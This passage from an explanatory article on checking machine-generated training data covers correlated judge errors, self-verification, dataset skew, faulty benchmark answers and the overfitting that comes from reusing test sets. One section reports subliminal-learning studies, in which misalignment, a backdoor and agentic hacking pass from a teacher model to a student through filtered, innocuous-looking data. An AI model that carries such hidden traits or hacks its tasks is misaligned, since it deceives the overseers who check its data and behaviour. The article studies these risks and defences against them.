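| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

Pairing across families lowered the correlation but barely changed how often both models accepted a false claim, partly because the cross-family pairs included some less accurate models. When the team removed that imbalance, joint false acceptance still differed by at most one percentage point between same-family and cross-family pairs. Correlation accounts for only about half of joint false acceptance, and the rest comes from the models' individual error rates. In the invoice example, lowering *r* from 0.36 to 0.26 would raise precision by about two points, as would lowering both checkers' false acceptance rates from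 10% to 8%.

Joint false acceptance rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, a spread much larger than the difference between same-family and cross-family pairs. A team should therefore choose a second checker by measuring its errors on labelled outputs rather than by which company made it. The overlap in errors may be larger in a real pipeline, because these models judged claims from fixed data sets, while a pipeline's checker judges the generator's own outputs.

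### Panels of judges

Some teams use a whole panel of models and take a majority vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much information such a panel adds. Nine judges from seven model families had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and their majority counted as the correct answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information, where *k* is the number of judges:

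effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

However many such judges a team adds, the result can't exceed 1/*r*, or about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On two other data sets the best member beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. Finding the best member requires labelled items, however. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges with the same accuracy. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy barely helped, and asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the panel to 1.94 effective votes.

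Some of these items are ambiguous, so the human majority is an imperfect standard. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes.

An average correlation can also understate how often a whole panel fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, collected answers from 67 models by 21 providers to 330 problems from MATH-500, a competition mathematics benchmark. Every model was wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%, compared with the roughly 2% predicted from correlations between pairs of models. With models this strong, some of the 17 may reflect faults in the answer key or the automatic grading. Where the key and grading were correct, no vote among the 67 models could have produced the right answer.

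Majority voting helps catch a wrong output only if most judges would reject it. With nine independent votes, the majority accepts a wrong output about 5% of the time if each vote has a 25% chance of accepting it, but about 95% of the time if each has a 75% chance.

Iyengar found both patterns using eight language-model judges and up to nine votes per answer, each cast by a randomly chosen judge. On MATH-500, at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers. Going from one vote to a majority of nine raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also that of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%. The ratio *T*/*F* fell slightly, from 1.84 to 1.79, and the share of problems the system answered correctly hardly changed. On GPQA, the nine votes cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of correct ones by 7%. The share of questions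 answered correctly rose by 1.2 points with four attempts per question and by 4.8 points with 64.

Extra votes lower precision whenever they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than true acceptances. A team can check whether this happens by running the panel on its labelled audit sample.

A panel of judges can still be useful when their errors overlap. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) describes such a panel at Amazon. A generator wrote product texts that were meant to support, contradict or leave open a stated detail, such as a colour. Seven models, each with three different prompts, judged 12,726 of these texts. Because their errors overlapped, the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The pipeline accepted the generator's intended label if the majority agreed with it, and an expert decided the other 1,416 cases.

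An expert audited 400 of the accepted labels and found 12 wrong. All 21 judges had agreed on 100 of the audited labels, and none of those was wrong. Scarinci and colleagues estimate that the process raised label accuracy from 90.5% to 97.9%. They also report 95.0% agreement between the panel and experts, but that figure is less informative because it counts accepted labels as correct, and experts never saw most of them.

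Kohli's unanimous panels were wrong much more often. One likely reason is that checking a colour against a product text is easier than judging an inference that people dispute. Amazon's check also used more varied evidence, because the intended label came from the generator's instructions while the judges read only the finished text.

### A model that checks its own work

A model that checks its own outputs has the same knowledge and blind spots as the generator, yet self-checking can still improve training data. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, gave Qwen3 models questions in mathematics, science and programming, with no answers, outside tools or stronger model to learn from. The model wrote eight solutions to each question and put each one through three checks:

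1. It guessed the question from the solution alone, then judged whether the guess matched the real question.
2. It looked for errors of fact and logic.
3. It judged whether the solution was correct.

Each check ran five times, and a solution entered the training set only if it passed every time. After training, the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on tests it had not trained on rose by 8.4 points in mathematics, 5.6 in science and 4.2 in programming. The 0.6-billion and 8-billion-parameter models also improved on average in all three subjects, although the smallest did slightly worse on one science test.

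These gains depended on the filtering. In programming, training on unfiltered solutions made the 4-billion-parameter model worse. In mathematics, the average gain fell from 8.4 to 4.9 points when a single question about correctness, also repeated five times, replaced the three checks.

Self-checking can work because a filter only has to accept correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Judging a solution is a different task from writing one, so the model may notice a slip when it rereads its work. But if the model misunderstands a concept, it will probably misunderstand it in both tasks, and repeating the check won't help.

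The gains also don't show how many accepted solutions were wrong, because imperfect data can still improve a model. Lee and Liang warn that training on self-generated data can reinforce systematic mistakes and make a model more confident in flawed reasoning. A team can reasonably filter data with a self-check, but it needs outside labels to measure how good the filtered data is.

### Validating one judge against another

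Teams sometimes use a second model instead of those outside labels. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes training data for AI agents that delegate work to other agents and have to decide which tools and files each one needs. GLM-5.2, the default language model throughout the process, also judged the recorded attempts and kept 2,871 of 4,413. To assess its judgments, the team had another model, GPT-6 Sol, judge 100 random attempts by the same criteria. The two models agreed on 91%.

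The 91% agreement is well above chance. Two judges that each accepted 65% of attempts at random would agree about 55% of the time, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.80. But agreement doesn't measure the judge's error rates. When two models disagree on whether to accept an attempt, exactly one is wrong, so the nine disagreements contain nine mistakes. The 91 agreements could contain any number of mistakes that both models made. If both accepted 20 attempts in which the finished work was subtly incomplete, they would still agree on 91%, but almost a third of the roughly 65 accepted attempts would be faulty.

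*From Procedures to Permissions* presents the comparison as a measure of how much the verdicts depend on the choice of judge, and it does measure that. A training experiment provides better evidence for the filter, since replacing the judge's selection with a random one made the trained models worse. To estimate the judge's true and false acceptance rates, people would have had to judge the 100 attempts themselves.

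### What makes a check more independent

Two checks tend to fail together when they rely on the same things, so a team can list what each possible check has in common with the generator. For the invoice reader, the list might look like this:

| Second check | What it shares with the invoice reader |
|---|---|
| The same model with a new prompt | The model, its training and the scan |
| A model from another company | The scan, and probably much of the training text |
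| The same model with a new, sharper scan | The model and its training |
| The purchase order | Nothing, if staff wrote it before the invoice arrived |
| The bank's record of the payment | Nothing, unless staff paid the amount the model had read |
| A person with the original invoice | Only what is unclear on the paper itself |

Changing the prompt does the least to reduce shared mistakes. Rewording it left Kohli's panel at about 2.2 effective votes. In the Amazon study, three models from different families with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts.

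Checking the model's reading against *different evidence*, such as a purchase order, catches more of these errors, because a smudge on the scan can't affect the purchase order. But the team needs to trace where the evidence came from. If a clerk pays whatever total the model reports, the bank record will match the reading even when the reading is wrong.

When an interpreter runs a program to find its output, a model's errors about the programming language can't affect the answer. But tests are less independent if the generator wrote them, because a model that misinterprets the task may write both a wrong program and a test that expects the same wrong result.

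*Measurement* does the same for claims about the physical world. If a robot's vision model classifies the gripper as holding a cup, a pressure sensor in the gripper is a better check than a second look at the same image.

People make mistakes too, but their mistakes overlap less than the models' do. Kohli estimates that a human panel on the same items would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, about twice as many as the models. Much of that advantage would disappear if the reviewers saw the model's summary of an invoice instead of the invoice itself.

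### What contradiction tests can reveal

A team can find some shared errors without labels by checking whether its checkers contradict themselves. Gorbett and colleagues use pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A checker that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two checkers each accept both claims, they have made the same mistake, whichever claim is false.

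The test misses cases in which both checkers accept the false claim and reject the true one. These verdicts are consistent, so the test can't distinguish them from correct ones. Suppose two checkers judge 100 pairs, each containing a true claim and a false one, and both accept the false claim in 10 pairs. If they also both accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the test reveals those 6 shared errors and misses the other 4.

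The test found 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' text answers, depending on the data set, after the team corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. For probes trained on both claims in each pair, it found 5% to 77%. Training on both claims makes a checker less likely to contradict itself but not necessarily more accurate, so a low count of contradictions doesn't prove that the checker is accurate.

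The invoice company could show each checker the same scan twice, once with the date given as 3 April and once as 4 March. The dates can't both be right, so a checker that accepts both is not a reliable check on dates. If both checkers accept April and reject March, the date affects their verdicts, but they may have misread the scan in the same way.

A team looking for the remaining errors can start with the accepted outputs that the checkers were least confident about. When Gorbett and colleagues ranked jointly accepted claims by confidence, 23% of the least confident tenth were false, compared with 10% of all jointly accepted claims. Reviewing the least confident outputs finds more errors for the same effort, but the team still needs a random sample to estimate how many errors remain in the data set.

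## What filtering does to the data set as a whole

Suppose the invoice company had a checker that accepted every correct reading and rejected every wrong one. The first pass would yield 310 readings, 300 from clean scans and 10 from poor ones. Half of the company's invoices are poor scans, but they would make up only about 3% of the training data, so the next model would have very few examples of the invoices that are hardest to read.

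The company cannot find this problem by checking the readings one at a time, because all 310 are correct. It has to compare the accepted readings, as a group, with the invoices the model will have to read.

### Easy tasks crowd out hard ones

Giving every task the same number of attempts favours easy tasks. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this in *DART-Math*, using part of MetaMathQA, a popular set of machine-written solutions to problems from the MATH collection. Of the five difficulty levels people had assigned to the original problems, the hardest contained the most problems. Yet 51.1% of the problems at that level had no machine-written solution in the data set, and the level supplied only 10.5% of the solutions.

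A team can find this bias by listing each difficulty group's share of the tasks beside its share of the accepted outputs. To correct it, Tong and colleagues changed how many attempts each problem received. One version of their method continued until every problem had 40 correct solutions. The other collected more solutions for harder problems, up to 192 for the hardest. Both stopped at a maximum number of attempts per problem. The team then trained four models on about 590,000 examples from each version, and on the same number from ordinary rejection sampling. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was as follows:

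| Model | Equal attempts | Equal correct solutions | More solutions for harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3% | 37.4% | 38.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2% | 38.7% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3% | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5% | 49.1% | 49.3% |

The two weaker models gained 3 to 4.5 points and the two stronger ones about 1 point or less. On GSM8K, the easiest of the six benchmarks, all four models did slightly worse when hard problems were favoured than with equal attempts. The team made about 150 million attempts, which took 160 days of computing on one A100 processor. Adding a single solution for each problem that ordinary sampling had missed took less computing but did little to improve accuracy on MATH.

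Retrying inputs to restore the balance requires a reliable checker. If the invoice company retried poor scans until they made up half of the data, five in six of the added readings would be wrong. It would be better to pay people to read a few hundred poor scans.

### Unusual answers disappear

The sum check rejects correct readings of discounted invoices, so these invoices can enter the data set only if the model misreads them, for example by reporting the total before the discount. The next model may then be trained on several wrong readings, all with the same mistake.

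Filtering can also reduce variety when the checker accepts some forms of correct answer less often than others, even if it excludes none entirely. Suppose 70% of the generator's correct answers use a standard method and 30% use an unusual one, and the checker accepts 95% of the standard answers and 60% of the unusual ones. The unusual method's share falls from 30% to about 21%, even though every accepted answer is correct. Repeated rounds of filtering and training can reduce it further.

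To find what is missing from the accepted data, the team should take the correct outputs its audit found in the rejected pile and sort them by type. It can also compare the accepted data with a random sample of real cases on features such as currency, layout and length.

Matching one feature at a time can miss differences in how features combine. Statisticians have begun to build tests that compare whole sets of images. Healthcare in Europe's *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (2026) reports that a team led from Virginia Tech compared synthetic mammograms with real patient data using methods from statistics and computational topology, which studies shape. Their standard is that a clinical trial on synthetic images should reach the same conclusion as one on real people.

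### Near-copies and leaked test items

Near-copies make a data set look larger than it is. If a supplier sends the same rental invoice every month, twelve accepted readings add little more than one would. Extra solutions to the same task can have a similar effect. Lee and Liang, for example, got worse results when they kept every solution that passed their self-checks than when they kept only the first.

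A *nearest-neighbour search* finds near-copies by comparing each output with every other and listing the most similar pairs. *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images* describes such a search between real bone scans and generated ones. The search found no exact copies. The closest pair scored 0.89 on a measure of structural similarity where identical images score 1. All skeletons look broadly alike, so the similarity between real scans of different patients would be a natural baseline for judging whether 0.89 is too close.

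The same search can compare the accepted data with the sealed test set. A generator may reproduce a public test question from its own training data, or a test invoice may have a near-copy among the training invoices. Suppose a model reads 31% of new invoices correctly, but 20 of the 100 test invoices have near-copies in its training data and it gets all 20 right. It would score about 45% on the test. Splitting the invoices into training and test sets by supplier before generation starts prevents most of this, because all of a supplier's invoices are then in the same set.

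Unpublished test questions help expose leaks that a search cannot find, such as those in data from another company. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) published 2,500 difficult questions in the benchmark *Humanity's Last Exam* and kept a further set private. A model that does much better on the public questions than on similar private ones was probably trained on the public ones.

### Keeping only what models fail

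The best-known example of a filter that concentrates errors is the one used to build Humanity's Last Exam. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI wanted a test that leading models could not yet pass, so they collected questions from experts in many fields and accepted only those for which leading models had failed to give the official answer. This favoured both difficult questions and questions whose official answer was wrong, because models fail both.

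Invented numbers show how strong this effect can be. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, and 50 of them have a wrong official answer. Models give that same wrong answer only 2% of the time, so 49 of the 50 survive the filter. How many sound questions survive depends on how good the models are:

| Sound questions the models answer correctly | Sound questions kept | Questions kept with a wrong official answer | Share of kept questions with a wrong official answer |
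|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 49 | 9% |
| 80% | 190 | 49 | 21% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 49 | 51% |

The experts make mistakes in 5% of the questions in every row. Better models remove more of the sound questions but almost none of the faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises.

Human reviewers missed the faulty questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They did not have to verify an answer's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions with a literature-search agent and human experts. It found that 29% of the answers conflicted with published evidence (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the audit covered 321 questions.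 The literature supported about half of the answers, and about a fifth depended on interpretation.

One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and its listed answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that only five atoms of oganesson had ever been made, that theory predicts it is a solid rather than a gas, and that published figures for the Earth's noble gases don't include it.

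Phan and colleagues then ran their own review and revised their paper. They estimated that experts disagreed with the official answer on about 18% of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and on 15.4% across the whole exam. The 18% would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question. That is much closer to FutureHouse's figure, so part of the gap comes from the rule for counting disagreements.

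*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rechecked all 2,500 questions. It passed 668 without changes, revised 1,143, and marked 689 as uncertain because the available experts and evidence could not settle them. Some of the revisions corrected only the wording or the explanation, so not all 1,143 revised questions had wrong answers.

After the revisions, seven models scored 8 to 12 points higher on the text-only questions, and 30 to 40 points higher on those where the team had changed the question or the answer. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, answered 19% of the changed questions correctly before the repairs and 49% afterwards, close to its 48% on the whole repaired exam. Errors had caused much of these questions' apparent difficulty. Experts made the final decisions on repairs, but language models helped to check the questions and suggest changes, so some new answers may favour what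 models tend to say.

Training pipelines use similar filters when they look for difficult examples. Schröder's pipeline kept programs whose output the model had predicted wrongly, which was safe because an interpreter supplied the correct output. When people or models write the reference answers, a mistaken answer can make a task look like the hardest in the set. A method like that of Tong and colleagues would then make many attempts at the task and keep only solutions that reach that mistaken answer. Before treating a task as difficult, a team should recheck its reference answer, starting with tasks where several good models agree on an answer that differs from the reference.

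### Traits that pass through harmless data

Unlike the effects described so far, the one reported in *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) apparently leaves no visible sign in the data. The researchers gave a language model, the *teacher*, a trait such as a love of owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed every output that broke a strict numerical format, then trained a copy of the original model, the *student*, on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal far more often than before, although the filtered data contained only numbers.

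Harmful traits passed to the student too. A teacher with broadly misaligned behaviour transmitted it through numbers, even after the team removed those with bad associations, such as 666. The teacher also transmitted it through mathematical reasoning that the team had filtered for correct answers and harmless content. Neither language-model classifiers nor people reading the examples could reliably detect the trait in the data.

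Transfer depended on the teacher and student being made from the same base model. Numbers generated by a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on the same model, but not those based on Qwen2.5. The later version in *Nature*, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, extends the condition to base models that behave alike.

A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Let *d* be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the student's, and let the matrix *J* describe how a model's outputs on some input change with its weights. On that input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *Jd*. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The part of this movement that points towards the teacher is proportional to

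*d*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jd* = |*Jd*|²

which is never negative, whatever the input. Imitating the teacher on numbers can therefore also move the student towards the teacher's other traits. If the two models started from unrelated weights, *d* would not be small and the approximation would fail. Cloud and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind for one sufficiently small step. It gives the direction of the change but does not show that a trait will become strong enough to notice.

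Correct and faithful text can also carry the signal. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. They discarded any paraphrase that a model judge scored at 0.95 or less for fidelity, on a scale from 0 to 1. Students trained on the dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The increase was 11 points for eagles and 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, with no clear effect for owls. The increases for dolphins and eagles were about the same when the sentences insulted those animals. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that paraphrasing reasoning data was not a reliable remedy, because it did not consistently stop the transfer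 while preserving what the student learned about the task.

Researchers dispute how often this happens in ordinary training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trace it to LoRA, a training method that saves computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a small correction to them. In their tests on open models, the effect was strongest when the correction's *rank*, which sets its size, was intermediate, and it disappeared when training changed all the weights. The effect also depended on the instructions given to the model. One Qwen model mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50% when the test used the same standing instructions as the training, but in only 13% when the test had none.

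LoRA is common, and a deployed model often keeps the instructions it had in training, so the effect may still occur in practice even though these results make it look fragile. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that traits other than simple preferences can transfer too, including a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) and a tendency to hack in tasks where the model acts as an agent, though again only in some set-ups.

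Item-by-item checks can't rule out subliminal learning when the generator and the next model share a base model, as they do in many training loops. Even a perfect correctness check would not help, because correct outputs can carry the signal. A team can test the generator for unwanted behaviour before using its outputs, record which model produced each item, and test the retrained model on behaviour unrelated to the task, using the same instructions as in training. Choosing a generator with a different base model also reduces the risk.

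Such tests require some idea of what to look for. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, developed a method for finding an unknown trait. One teacher generates data for several different tasks, and the team trains a separate copy of the base model on each set. The skills that the copies learn differ from task to task, while the teacher's trait should change all of them in much the same way. The method takes the average change in the weights, Δ, and the matrix *S* that describes how the changes vary between copies, and calculates

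estimated trait direction ∝ *S*⁻¹Δ

Applying *S*⁻¹ shrinks the components along which the copies vary most and leaves the consistent ones. Exaggerating the estimated direction made models mention the teacher's favourite animal in unrelated answers, and removing it suppressed the preference with almost no loss of skill. The method always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no trait, so a person has to judge what it means. Egan and colleagues tested it only on animal preferences.

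### Training with and without the accepted data

A team can check for each of these problems separately, but it also needs to know whether the accepted data is useful overall. To test this directly, it can train two models from the same starting point with the same settings, one on the existing data and the other on the existing data plus the accepted outputs, and then compare them on the same real cases. A third model, trained on the existing data plus an equal number of unfiltered outputs, would show how much of any gain comes from the filter. The invoice company should report results for clean and poor scans separately, because an improvement on clean scans could hide a decline on poor ones.

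Medical imaging has many such comparisons, because real scans are scarce and confidential. Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images*, a review in the journal *JMIR AI*, collected 160 studies that used synthetic images to train diagnostic models. Adding synthetic images to real ones produced these median changes:

| Measure | Median change |
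|---|---|
| Precision in classification | +7.8% |
| Recall (the share of real cases found) | +5.3% |
| Accuracy | +4.3% |
| Overlap with the correct outline when marking organs or tumours | +1.2% |

These are relative changes, so a 4.3% gain would raise accuracy from 80% to about 83.4%. The medians are positive, so adding synthetic images helped in about half or more of the comparisons on each measure. The true benefit may be smaller, because journals are more likely to publish successful methods.

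Replacing the real images was usually worse than adding to them. With synthetic images alone, the median overlap score fell by 10.2%. In one exception, *Synthetic bone marrow images augment real samples*, researchers replaced real training images with synthetic ones in steps of 10% and tested each resulting leukaemia classifier on real patients. Performance remained stable as the synthetic share grew. Replacing data in steps usefully extends the with-and-without test because it can show the point at which synthetic examples start to do harm.

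Only 50 of the 160 studies in the review had human readers assess image quality, while 101 reported an automated assessment. The automated measures covered different things, such as similarity to real images, variety, and whether the generator had memorised its training images. A good score on one is weak evidence of a good score on the others. For example, a generator that copied a few real scans perfectly would produce realistic images with almost no variety.

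Folguera-Profitós and colleagues judged only 60 of the studies to have a low overall risk of bias. More than 80% gave incomplete information on sample size or on how much the results varied, so the reviewers could not combine the studies into a single estimate with a confidence interval. For most of the individual gains, readers cannot tell whether the improvement exceeds chance.

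## Retraining until the model passes its test

After comparing the test scores of models trained with and without the accepted data, the company must decide whether the better model is good enough to release. Teams often set a pass mark for this. If the model falls short, engineers train it again after changing the data, a setting such as the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step), or only the *seed*, a number that fixes the random starting weights and the order of the examples. They test the new model on the same items and repeat until a model passes.

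When a team retrains a model until it passes a test, the passing score usually overstates the model's ability. Any test score is partly luck, because a model may happen to do better on the chosen items than it would on others, and a team that stops at the first pass has probably kept a lucky run. Each retraining gives an inadequate model another chance to pass, just as retrying an output gives a wrong reading another chance to be accepted.

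### Twenty attempts at one test

Suppose a much-improved invoice reader has a true accuracy of 80%, meaning it would correctly read 80% of all the invoices the company might give it. The company tests it on 500 invoices and requires a score of at least 83%. The standard error of the score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points, so the model has about a 5% chance of passing.

Now suppose engineers retrain it 20 times without improving its true accuracy. If the scores vary independently, the chance that at least one run passes is

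1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

The best of the 20 scores will be about 83.3% on average, more than 3 points too high.

In practice, the scores are not independent, because every run faces the same 500 invoices. If those invoices happen to be easy, all the runs score well. Let *r* be the correlation between two runs' scores that this shared luck produces. The average excess in the best score shrinks in proportion to √(1 − *r*). The chance of a pass also falls:

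| Correlation between scores (*r*) | Chance that at least one of 20 runs passes | Average excess in the best score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 3.3 points |
| 0.5 | 34% | 2.4 points |
| 0.9 | 14% | 1.1 points |
| 1 | 5% | none |

When the correlation is high, several passes are little better than one, because an easy test set would produce them all.

The correlation between versions of a model is hard to guess. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, compared five fine-tuned versions of one small language model on two benchmarks. The correlation between versions was about 0.90 across all the individual questions, but only 0.46 for the average of the two benchmark scores. The average gives both benchmarks equal weight, although one has 1,319 questions and the other 14,042. As a result, 91% of the chance variation came from the smaller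 benchmark, on which the versions were much less alike. When Yang and Chen treated whole subjects in the larger benchmark, instead of single questions, as the randomly sampled units, the correlation rose to 0.92.

Real runs also differ in true accuracy, so choosing the highest-scoring one brings some improvement. If true accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the luck in each score were independent, the highest-scoring of 20 runs would score 83.8% on average, while its true accuracy would average 80.9%. The company would have good reason to prefer that run, but it shouldn't report the run's score as the model's accuracy.

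### How many test items are enough

For one model, the chance that its score on *n* random items differs from its true accuracy by more than *e* is at most 2exp(−2*e*²*n*), a result known as Hoeffding's inequality. For *k* models, the chance that any score is that far off is at most *k* times as large, as Blum and Hardt (2015) note in *The Ladder*. Setting this limit equal to *d*, the risk the team will accept, gives

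*n* = ln(2*k*/*d*) / (2*e*²)

To estimate accuracy to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence, a team needs about 4,600 items for one model and 8,400 for 20. The number less than doubles because it grows with the logarithm of *k*, the number of models. The formula is conservative because it holds for any level of accuracy. For models known to be near 80%, a normal approximation gives about 1,500 and 3,700 items.

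The guarantee limits how far the best score can be from the model's true accuracy, but it doesn't remove the upward bias. If the best of 20 models scored 83% on 8,400 items, the company could be 95% confident that its true accuracy was at least 81%. With 500 items, the same formula would give a margin of about 8 points.

The formula also requires the team to choose all *k* models before seeing any results. Suppose the team learns after each attempt whether the model passed, and uses that to decide what to train next. There are two possible second models, one for each result, then four possible third models, and so on, for a total of about 2^20 (roughly a million) possible models over 20 attempts. The guarantee has to cover them all, because nobody knows in advance which ones the team will train. Using 2^20 for *k* gives about 22,000 items. Showing the team exact scores would create even more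 possibilities.

Stopping at the first pass is a milder case. The team trains a fifth model only if the first four failed, so only one sequence of results can lead to it. That leaves 20 possible models, and 8,400 items are again enough. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) uses this argument in a system that automatically tests each new version of a model. When testing stops at the first pass, the system requires a new test set as soon as a version passes or the agreed number of attempts runs out. Developers can then use the old set as validation data. The system is also designed so that different people supply the test set and build the models.

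A narrow margin still requires a large test set. For 32 attempts with pass-or-fail feedback and 99.99% confidence, Renggli and colleagues calculate that a team needs 6,279 items to measure accuracy within 5 points and about 157,000 to measure it within 1 point. Measuring the difference between a new model and the old one within 1 point takes about 640,000 items, but only 67,000 if the two models disagree on at most a tenth of them. People then need to label only the items on which the models disagree, about 2,200 for each new version, because the other items can't affect the difference.

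### Limiting what developers learn from a test

Another way to make a test set last is to give developers less information about it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a *reusable holdout*, which answers questions about a model without giving direct access to the held-out data. To report a model's accuracy, a program follows these steps:

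1. It calculates the model's accuracy on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, it reports the training figure. It adds random noise to the threshold so that developers can't work out exactly where the holdout figure lies.
3. If they differ by more, it reports the holdout figure with random noise added, and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
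4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

As long as a model scores about the same on the training and holdout sets, developers learn only that the scores are close. When the scores differ, the noise hides the effect of any single item. Developers can therefore test against the holdout set a very large number of times, provided that few of those tests count against the budget.

Dwork and colleagues showed the danger of an ordinary holdout set by generating 20,000 data points, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They split the data into a training half and a holdout half, picked 500 measurements that appeared related to the label in both halves, and combined them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout half. When they repeated the procedure with the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed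 close to 50%. They used a smaller threshold and less noise than the mathematical guarantee requires, so the experiment supports the method but does not test the guarantee.

A large model that has nearly memorised its training data will do much better on it than on the holdout set, so almost every question will use up some of the budget. The proof allows the initial figure to come from other sources, so a team could use a validation set instead of the training set.

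Blum and Hardt's *Ladder* is simpler. They designed it for competitions in which participants submit many models and see their scores on a public leaderboard:

1. The organiser chooses a step size, such as 1 point.
2. The program calculates the new model's score on the test set.
3. If the score beats the best published score by more than one step, the program rounds it to the nearest step and publishes it as the new best.
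4. Otherwise, the program shows the old best score again.

If four models in turn scored 80.2%, 80.9%, 81.6% and 81.4%, their developers would see 80%, 80%, 82% and 82%. They would learn nothing from the small differences that are mostly luck.

To test the Ladder, Blum and Hardt simulated an attack on a test with yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits random guesses, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each item. With exact scores, the attacker's apparent advantage can grow in proportion to √(*k*/*n*) after *k* submissions, even though the model has learned nothing useful for new items. With the Ladder, the attack produced only a small bias. On 1,785 real submissions to a competition hosted by the company Kaggle, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the usual scoring. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the result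 shows that the Ladder does little harm, but the evidence that it can help comes from the simulated attack.

The protection weakens if one participant can use several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of items the Ladder needs for its guarantee grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The protection also weakens when developers see results on several criteria, because each combination of criteria can have its own best model. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) proves that the number of items needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria, up to a limit set by the number of submissions.

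Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. When the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, the final submission ranked first on the reused test data but not on held-out data in 49% of trials on average. When the attacker also saw the results on each criterion for every submission that no earlier one had matched on all criteria, the average was 95%. The attacks used thousands of submissions, and they leave open how often this happens in ordinary development. The invoice company still needs separate results for clean and poor scans, but it should give them to the people deciding on the release and keep them from the engineers between attempts.

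### How much harm reuse does in practice

Researchers have reused public test sets for years, apparently with less damage than the theory allows. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two widely used image collections, by following the original methods. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models barely changed. Most of the drop came from differences between the old and new images, and little from overfitting to the old tests.

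Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect of tuning directly on test data. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks. In each run, they tried 30 settings and compared the setting that did best on the validation set with the one that did best on the test set. Choosing on the test set raised the average test score by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE, a small language task. In 35 of 40 combinations of model and task, the gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

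When every model was tuned on the test set, the ranking hardly changed, because all the scores rose by similar amounts. When only one model had this advantage, it often overtook at least one rival, as 18 of the 40 models did. The stable ranking is less reassuring for a company with a fixed pass mark, because more models pass when all the scores rise. The experiment used randomly chosen settings, and a search that learns from earlier scores might inflate scores more.

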